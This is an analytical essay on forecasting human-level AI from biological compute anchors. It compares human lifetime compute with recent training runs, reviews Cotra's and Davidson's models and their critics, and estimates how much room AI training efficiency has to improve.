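A learner that needs little data can still need a lot of compute, and vice versa. Carlsmith's central estimate implies that a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP by age 18. Dividing that by 200 million words gives the first row of this table.

| Learner | Words or tokens | FLOP per word or token | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to age 18 | 2 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²³ |
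| GPT-3 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 10¹² | 3 × 10²³ |

GPT-3 trained on 1,500 times as many words as a person hears, but the person's brain did about 3,000 times as much computation per word, so their total compute is within a factor of two. This near-match is partly luck, because most of what the brain does has nothing to do with words, and its speed could be a hundred times higher or lower than the estimate used here. The comparison still shows that two learners can use very different amounts of data and the same amount of compute.

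Engineers can bring models closer to the brain's balance of data and compute, most simply by reusing data. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on the same total amount of new text. The early BabyLM winners went over their 100 million words many more times than that, so training on as little language as a child hears doesn't imply using the same amount of compute as a child. In 2024 the organisers found that entrants' scores were strongly related to the compute they used, and the next year they limited training to ten passes over the data.

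EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system from 2024, gets more from its experience by learning to predict what will happen in a game and using those predictions to plan. After two hours of play at each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human benchmark in 15. It did very badly at some games that require long exploration, scoring about 100 in Private Eye, where the human score is around 70,000. Two hours per game is far less than AlphaStar's thousands of years of play, but the Atari games are much simpler than StarCraft, and EfficientZero V2 did a lot of computing for each step it played.

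A larger network also needs less data to reach the same skill, and the brain's 100 trillion synapses far outnumber the 5 trillion or so parameters that Patel attributes to frontier models. He argues that size can't explain the gap. He relies on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted to DeepMind's training runs in a study usually called Chinchilla:

error = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

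N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides a fixed amount of compute optimally between N and D, the middle term is about 0.82 times the last one. An infinitely large network would remove the middle term. The last term could then grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the error, so D could shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10, which would still leave a gap of tens of thousands.

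The calculation is right if the formula still holds for networks far larger than their data would normally justify. Gwern suspects that it doesn't. He proposes that brains are enormously oversized networks that make very large adjustments while learning from a small, varied set of data. Such a network would perform badly for most of its training and memorise little, then settle on solutions that apply widely. Researchers could test this by training a model with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps at high learning rates. Gwern rates his proposal as unlikely. If it were true, developers could use much less data, and perhaps somewhat less compute, without finding a new kind of algorithm.

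### The largest training runs of 2025 and 2026

Compute has grown along with data. According to Our World in Data, the amount used to train notable models has risen about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The previous highest was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025.

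| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Lifetimes of 10²⁴ FLOP | Share of Cotra's 10²⁷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.3 | 0.03% |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 | 0.25% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 940 | 94% |

The two newest figures are less certain than the older ones. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that when developers reveal little about a model's data or chips, Epoch AI may estimate its training compute by comparing the model's test scores with those of other models. Depending on the evidence, Epoch AI expects the true figure to be within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of its estimate nine times out of ten. For Astra, the narrowest range would be about 3 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the widest about 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁸.

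OpenAI's description of its hardware fits the central figure. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes Astra as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processors). One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the precision common in training. If 100,000 of them ran at 30 percent of that speed, 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take a little under five months.

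Astra may not be the largest training run, because about half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general ability in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), while Astra had scored 166.

Companies could have done a 10²⁷ FLOP training run sooner. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that a run this large ties up chips for months, and that most companies would have had to spread it over several data centres, which wastes computing power. Training existing models to reason gave similar improvements with much less compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the older GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also correctly expected OpenAI to use more again for GPT-6.

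OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. OpenAI also says the model has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary software, it scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task. Grok 4, with about half the compute, solved about 16 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the bulk of which preceded ARC-AGI-3 in the same series. A twofold difference in compute is unlikely to explain that much improvement in a little over a year, so most of it must have come from better methods and data.

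### What a run of 10²⁷ FLOP implies

*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI says Astra probably marks the start of AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A supporter of the lifetime anchor could call this a remarkable success, because Cotra multiplied a lifetime's compute by 1,000 to get 10²⁷ FLOP, and six years later OpenAI made this claim about a model trained with 94 percent of that amount.

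The match is weaker than it looks. Cotra was estimating the compute needed for AI that could speed up economic growth tenfold, and nothing like that has happened. Her estimate also assumed the methods of 2020, and the methods of 2026 achieve more with each FLOP. The Compute has also been split differently between model size and data than she expected. She expected a transformative model to do about ten times as much computing per second as a brain, and one of her reasons for the factor of 1,000 was that GPT-3 had already trained on about 100 lifetimes of data. Frontier models are much smaller than the one she had in mind, and they train on far more text than GPT-3 did. If Astra does turn out to be transformative, that will support the short-horizon hypothesis at least as much as this estimate, since so much of a language model's training consists of predicting the next word.

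Astra's shortcomings are equally weak evidence against the lifetime anchor. Even assuming the anchor was right, Cotra gave only even odds that 1,000 lifetimes of compute would be enough, with a long tail of higher amounts. After she allowed for what companies could already afford, her median was 10²⁸ FLOP, about ten times what Astra used.

Critics of scaling conclude from the same run that a lack of compute was never the problem, since 940 lifetimes of it have not produced a system that learns a new job as readily as a person does. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that some jobs offer too little data to learn from. Recordings of psychotherapy sessions barely exist, for example, so a learner that needs thousands of times as much experience as a person could never become a therapist. Conditions also change. Some top StarCraft players believed that AlphaStar's results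 levelled off because its opponents studied its habits while the program had stopped learning.

The essay's claim that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any field, and might never, was too strong, since they have now helped settle open mathematical problems. Its point about scarce data holds up better. Forethought, a research group that studies how AI might speed up its own development, accepts that models learn less efficiently than people and expects this to continue for some time. But it argues that AI could match people at AI research anyway, because a company can run many fast copies that have read nearly everything in the field. Those copies might find a learning algorithm that needs as little data as a person does.

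Such an algorithm would probably be useful far beyond the tasks on which the AI developed it. AlphaZero's learning algorithm, for example, mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is no good at Go. Forethought also notes that models understand today's methods from millions of examples written by people, which won't exist for a method an AI has just invented. A model that needs many examples to learn would have to produce much of that material itself, which Forethought expects to slow progress without stopping it. On this forecast, poor data efficiency might delay human-level AI without ruling it out for systems descended from current ones.

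Byrnes expects a brain-like algorithm to need less than one lifetime of compute. A language model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, or 940 lifetimes, doesn't run that algorithm, so the success or failure of the training run doesn't test his estimate.

The strongest objection to drawing conclusions from the match is that models have no single level of ability to compare with a person's. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a record mathematics score of 170 for Astra but a software score of 164, behind the 167 of the earlier Claude Fable 5.1. Models differ much more from people than from each other. Forethought expects that the first AI to match human researchers overall will be far ahead of them in speed and knowledge but far behind in learning from few examples. If so, no single training run would mark the point at which a model became as capable as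 an adult, and there would be no single amount of compute to compare with that of a human lifetime.

Lifetimes and training runs can still be compared one task at a time. If Astra does a task as well as a person, learning it with the methods and data of 2026 took at most 940 lifetimes of compute. If Astra can't do the task, 940 lifetimes used that way were not enough. Both limits depend on the speed assumed for the brain. The run amounts to about 9 lifetimes at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and about 94,000 at 10¹³ FLOP/s.

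## How the choice of analogy moves forecasts

To turn an amount of compute into a date, a forecaster has to estimate when developers will be able to use that much. That depends on better algorithms as well as faster chips and bigger budgets, because better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations. Forecasters therefore work in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms since a chosen starting year. In an example from Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 would then count as 10²⁷ in the units of Cotra's hypotheses, which assume 2020 methods.

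### A worked example

The largest training runs of 2020 used roughly 10²³ FLOP. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year from then on, the time it takes to reach a target is:

years = log(target ÷ 10²³) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI's later figures, based on data from 2020 to 2025 and on companies' plans, give 10.7-fold.

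| Target (FLOP) | Where it comes from | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | One human lifetime, with no adjustment | 1.8 years (2022) | 1.0 years (2021) |
| 10²⁷ | Lifetime anchor | 7.2 years (2027) | 3.9 years (2024) |
| 10³¹ | Neural network, short horizon | 14.4 years (2034) | 7.8 years (2028) |
| 10³⁸ | Neural network, long horizon | 27.0 years (2047) | 14.6 years (2035) |
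| 10⁴¹ | Evolution anchor | 32.4 years (2052) | 17.5 years (2037) |

At the slower rate, a forecast based on the evolution anchor is 25 years later than one based on the lifetime anchor. At the faster rate, the difference is about 14 years, because each order of magnitude takes one year instead of nearly two. Faster growth therefore reduces the effect of the choice of biological anchor, at least as measured in years.

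Epoch AI's figure of 10.7 combines growth of 3.6 times a year in physical compute with a gain of three times a year from algorithms. Physical compute alone happens to have grown as fast as Cotra and Davidson expected the two combined to grow. At that rate, training runs that used 10²³ FLOP in 2020 would pass 10²⁶ in the middle of 2025. The first model above that level in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, so the physical part of the estimate holds up well. The gain from algorithms is harder to check because nobody can count it directly, as they can chips.

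If the faster rate is right, effective compute had reached a little over 10³⁰ FLOP by the end of 2026. That is about a thousand times the lifetime anchor's median, yet AI has not sped up economic growth tenfold. This counts against the lifetime anchor as Cotra defined it, but not decisively, because her estimate was so uncertain that it still puts about a quarter of the hypothesis's probability above 10³⁰. The short-horizon median is less than ten times the effective compute reached by the end of 2026.

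Neither growth rate can continue forever. Cotra expected spending on the largest run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then to double only every two years, up to a limit set by the size of the economy. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only 20 percent a year. The price of renting a 2022 Nvidia chip had also risen by half since the previous December, although old chips normally get cheaper. If chips are already this scarce, the largest runs may not keep growing 3.6-fold a year.

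The table also puts no limit on how much algorithms can improve. Its date of 2035 for reaching 10³⁸ FLOP requires algorithms to become about 9 million times more efficient, at a threefold gain every year. Cotra thought the gain for the long-horizon hypothesis would level off at about 10,000-fold. With her limit and Epoch AI's growth rates, the date becomes 2040.

Neither column shows that each target is the middle of a very wide range. The columns also leave out the time developers need to build and train a model once they can afford it, and the fact that some would need data that doesn't exist yet. But AI that helps with AI research could make effective compute grow faster than assumed in either column.

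### Cotra's forecast and its successors

In 2020, Cotra estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Two years later, she moved the 50 percent date to about 2040 and raised her estimate of the chance that it would arrive by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent.

She had partly changed her mind about what a transformative model has to do. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do nearly all the work people do remotely, especially science. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate everything else. A model that writes code and runs experiments might not have to learn unfamiliar skills as quickly as a person does, so she gave more weight to short horizons. She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had estimated. At the growth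 rates she had assumed, that correction moves her forecast only two or three years earlier, so most of the change in her forecast must have had other causes.

Later she gave 2031 or 2032 as her 50 percent date, though for a less demanding milestone than transformative AI. Her *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) revises another forecast after two months. METR, the research group where she now works, measures how long software tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In January 2026 she expected this length to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, up from 5 for the previous version, and she called her forecast much too conservative. She gave a 10 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026.

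Davidson's 2023 model kept Cotra's framework and added the effect of AI on its own development. As AI automates more research, algorithms and chips improve faster, and investors spend more. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* defines the milestone as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. According to Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the predicted time from AI that can do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do them all is about three years.

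In 2025 John Crox got a date of about 2030 from Davidson's model by updating its growth rates and lowering its compute requirement, though Alexander attributes the result to the growth rates, which came from Epoch AI. The growth rates alone moved the model's central forecast from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the compute needed for full automation with 2022 methods from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP gave 2032 on its own. Both changes together gave late 2028, and averaging over faster and slower scenarios gave 2030.

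Crox based the lower requirement on what AI systems could already do rather than on biology. Crox judged that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, then used Davidson's estimate of how much more effective compute it takes to get from there to 100 percent. The 2.5 percent is a rough guess, but people can check it against what AI systems do, unlike a claim about evolution.

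The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has gone further in the same direction by keeping Cotra's effective compute but no longer using brains to estimate how much of it AI needs. Its model instead uses METR's measurements to set the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid 2028.

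### The error in algorithmic progress

Alexander traces most of Cotra's error to her estimate of how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed a 1.3-fold gain each year instead of a threefold one. Her estimates of company spending and of how much compute a dollar would buy were close.

Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best network of 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers could work directly on an image test but had no transformative model to practise on.

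Her caution explains only part of the mistake. The study's own rate, a halving every 16 months, is a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, which would also have been far too low. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on the task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already found most of the simple ways to reduce the compute required, while frontier models still had plenty of room to improve.

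Over the whole forecast, effective compute grew about three times as fast each year as Cotra expected. Faster algorithmic progress accounts for a factor of 2.3 and faster growth in physical compute for a factor of 1.3. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would have put forecast growth at about 8.3-fold a year and moved the short-horizon target in the table from 2034 to 2029.

Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. The blogger Nostalgebraist called it weak at the time, but only in passing, in a critique mainly about chip prices. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in 2022 that progress would be faster. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single numbers for rates that were uncertain and could change. He was right, since the model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as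 early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

### What the average hides

Alexander reports that Cotra's median forecast barely changes if one drops the strangest anchors and keeps only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

This follows from her weights. In order of increasing compute, the lifetime anchor and the short horizon together have 25 percent of the probability, the genome anchor raises the total to 35 percent, and the medium horizon raises it to 65 percent. The halfway point therefore falls within the medium-horizon hypothesis, and it stays there if the lifetime anchor's 5 percent and the evolution anchor's 10 percent are both removed. The medium-horizon estimate of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP corresponds to 2041 at the slower growth rate and 2031 at the faster one.

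The choice of analogy can still matter, because this result depends on Cotra's weights. Someone convinced that training has to repeat evolution's work would give the evolution anchor a weight of 100 percent instead of 10 and get 2037 or 2052 from the table. Someone equally convinced by the lifetime anchor would get 2024 or 2027. These two people would make very different plans, and an average of their forecasts would match neither person's view.

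Alexander goes too far in suggesting that the choice of horizon hardly matters compared with the growth of effective compute. At the slower growth rate, moving from the short horizon to the long one delays the target by about 13 years. Switching to the faster rate while keeping the long horizon brings the target forward by about 12. The growth rate explains why Cotra's published median was too late, but the choice of horizon matters just as much to anyone who accepts only one horizon.

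### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that no calculation of this kind could work. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can use 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. They don't know how the first human-level AI will use computation, so in his view they have no reason to expect the amount it uses to match a human's either.

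Yudkowsky's historical example is the roboticist Hans Moravec. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, based on the brain's operations per second, and in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Computers became powerful enough roughly on schedule, but the AI didn't appear. Cotra answers that such early forecasts left out training. That doesn't address what Yudkowsky considers the deeper problem, which is that a forecaster who doesn't know how the AI will work can't tell what else the calculation has left out.

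Moravec's 1988 book is a weaker example than it seems. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to have the computing power needed for humanlike performance before 2010, but he described robots that reason far better than people as half a century away.

Yudkowsky also objected to treating new methods as a steady reduction in the compute needed. If algorithms simply became twice as efficient every two or three years, the methods of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with perhaps 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He considered this plainly false. He argued that whoever builds human-level AI in 2040 will use a method that nobody knows today, and that the compute it needs may be unrelated to the efficiency trend.

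Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on electricity seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power and had shown insect-like abilities at roughly the power an insect uses. AI has followed this pattern with computation, and electricity is useful mainly because it powers computation. Carl Shulman argued that compute has grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers has grown by only a few, and that researchers tend to find new methods once they have enough compute to try them.

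Christiano offered evidence from chess. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about 50 times less compute than the winner. Modern hardware would have given it a much larger advantage, well over 1,000-fold. But 1995 software can't reach today's standard with any realistic amount of compute. Hardware therefore looks more important for making an old result easier to reproduce, while software looks more important for making a new one possible. Human-level AI would be a new result, which favours Yudkowsky's position. Nobody knows whether the methods of 2020 would produce a transformative model even with 10³⁸ FLOP.

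Cotra's method has since held up better than Alexander expected. He finds that progress has mostly been smooth and measurable, and that no change in AI methods has been large enough to make effective compute useless as a measure. He thinks the reasoning models of 2024 visibly bent the trend but were not a new paradigm.

Yudkowsky was nevertheless right that 2052 was too late. He had argued that AI would arrive sooner whether or not deep learning succeeded quickly, because if it didn't, people would look hard for something better. His objection remains sound for any forecast whose date depends on an invention. It has mattered less since 2020 because researchers have made so much progress by improving a method they already had.

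### A date that depends on a discovery

Byrnes's forecast is of this kind, so the table can't be used to date it. The largest training runs already use far more compute than he thinks a brain-like algorithm would need, so the missing part is the algorithm. In 2025 he guessed that discovering it would take 5 to 25 years, which means between 2030 and 2050. Growth in compute at either rate wouldn't change those dates much, except by helping researchers run experiments.

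GPT-6 Astra's training run used about as much compute as 940 human lifetimes, so a company that knew the algorithm could use the same chips to train hundreds of brain-like models, or one much larger than a brain. If the discovery came ten years later and physical compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year, the largest run would be about 370,000 times bigger. Even at 1.5-fold a year, it would be nearly 60 times bigger. So the later the discovery comes, the more suddenly AI could improve afterwards.

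Byrnes still allows several years for building software around the algorithm, but compute would not hold developers back as it does in Cotra's model, where each advance requires a larger training run.

Davidson's model assumes that AGI comes from improving and scaling current methods, so it can't represent a jump like this and instead predicts a transition lasting several years, with many partly capable systems along the way. Byrnes would expect much less warning, since an undiscovered algorithm produces no partial results for forecasters to plot.

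A forecaster who is unsure whether human-level AI will come from scaling or from a new algorithm should count both routes. If scaling has a 30 percent chance of producing it by 2035, and a new algorithm has a separate 30 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51 percent, assuming the two are independent. They are probably not independent, because language models that can do AI research might find the new algorithm. In that case, growth in effective compute would bring Byrnes's date forward even if language models never reached human level in every respect.

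### The lifetime as a measure of room for improvement

Forecasters can use the compute in a human lifetime to predict how much compute the first human-level AI will need, and also to estimate how much less compute training could need afterwards. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, imagine an AI that can replace every researcher at an AI company, and ask how far that AI could improve its own software if the company never bought another chip.

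They suppose that training it takes 10²⁸ FLOP and that, in use, it gets as much research done per FLOP as an expert's brain. The expert's brain performed only about 10²⁴ FLOP while growing up:

10²⁸ ÷ 10²⁴ = 10⁴

AI training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. Davidson and Houlden widen this to between 100 and 1 million times because the brain's speed and the AI's training compute are both uncertain.

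The less compute the first such system needs, the closer it already is to human efficiency and the less it can gain by catching up. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) used the same method but assumed that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP, and so found a potential gain of five orders of magnitude. GPT-6 Astra apparently took about a hundredth of that compute. If its computations were as useful as a brain's, which nobody has shown, the same calculation would give a potential gain of only three orders of magnitude.

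Human learning is probably not the best possible, so Davidson and Houlden also estimate how far an AI could go beyond it.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Far more experience than a lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical limits | 3 to 100 times |
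| Combining and extending the strengths of different people's brains | 3 to 10 times |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct exchange of information between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 7,000, or nearly four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high figures gives about 14 orders. Davidson and Houlden reduce the top of the range to ten orders, partly because some of the gains may overlap.

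The largest item rests on a comparison with language models. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ moments of experience, at one a second for 30 years. Under the rule from the Chinchilla study, a language model should get about 20 tokens per parameter. If brains followed the same rule, a much smaller network with much more experience could perform as well with tens of thousands of times less compute. Learning from little data, usually counted as one of the brain's strengths, may be a necessity that uses more compute, because nobody lives long enough to take in that much experience. But brains may not follow the rule, and most of the other figures are guesses.

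In total, Davidson and Houlden allow for 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this would equal 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. In their simulations, the AI has about a 60 percent chance of fitting at least three years of progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance of fitting in ten years' worth. They say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

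### Charging evolution's work to the human side

The calculation counts the compute a person uses to learn in one lifetime, but not the compute used by the evolution that made the brain. Changing that assumption changes the first part of the estimate, the gap between the AI and human learning.

| What counts as human learning | Total (FLOP) | Room for an AI that takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train |
|---|---|---|
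| One lifetime | 10²⁴ | 10,000-fold |
| One lifetime plus an inheritance worth 99 more | 10²⁶ | 100-fold |
| One lifetime plus an inheritance worth 9,999 more | 10²⁸ | None |
| One lifetime plus all of evolution | 10⁴¹ | None, since the AI already used 10¹³ times less |

The bottom row is consistent with AI researchers learning something useful from brains, because an engineer who understood how the brain learns wouldn't have to repeat evolution's search, just as a child doesn't have to.

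The two middle rows are a more serious challenge. If a newborn inherits abilities that engineers can't write into an AI by hand, some of the AI's 10²⁸ FLOP goes to producing them, and a better learning algorithm alone would not save that compute. Nobody knows how many lifetimes of training the inheritance is worth. In the genomic bottleneck experiments, it was worth less than one ordinary training run, but those networks inherited a few simple skills rather than a faster way of learning.

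The number of lifetimes the inheritance is worth affects how much progress could speed up. According to Davidson and Houlden, fitting ten years of progress into one requires that the limits be more than ten orders of magnitude away and that research stay productive until close to them. If the inheritance is worth about 10,000 lifetimes, the gap between the AI and human learning disappears, leaving only the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond human learning, which is too few. Three years of progress in one would still be possible.

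Evolution's work fits better in another part of Davidson and Houlden's model, the difficulty of finding improvements. They estimate that each time total research effort doubles, software improves by about 1.2 doublings, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If this number is above 1, progress speeds up as the AI improves itself, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. Someone who thinks that most of natural selection's long search was unavoidable should expect a low number, even if a brain-like algorithm would take very little compute to run once found. Davidson and Houlden base their estimate on the record of AI research, mainly on image recognition, and adjust it by judgment.
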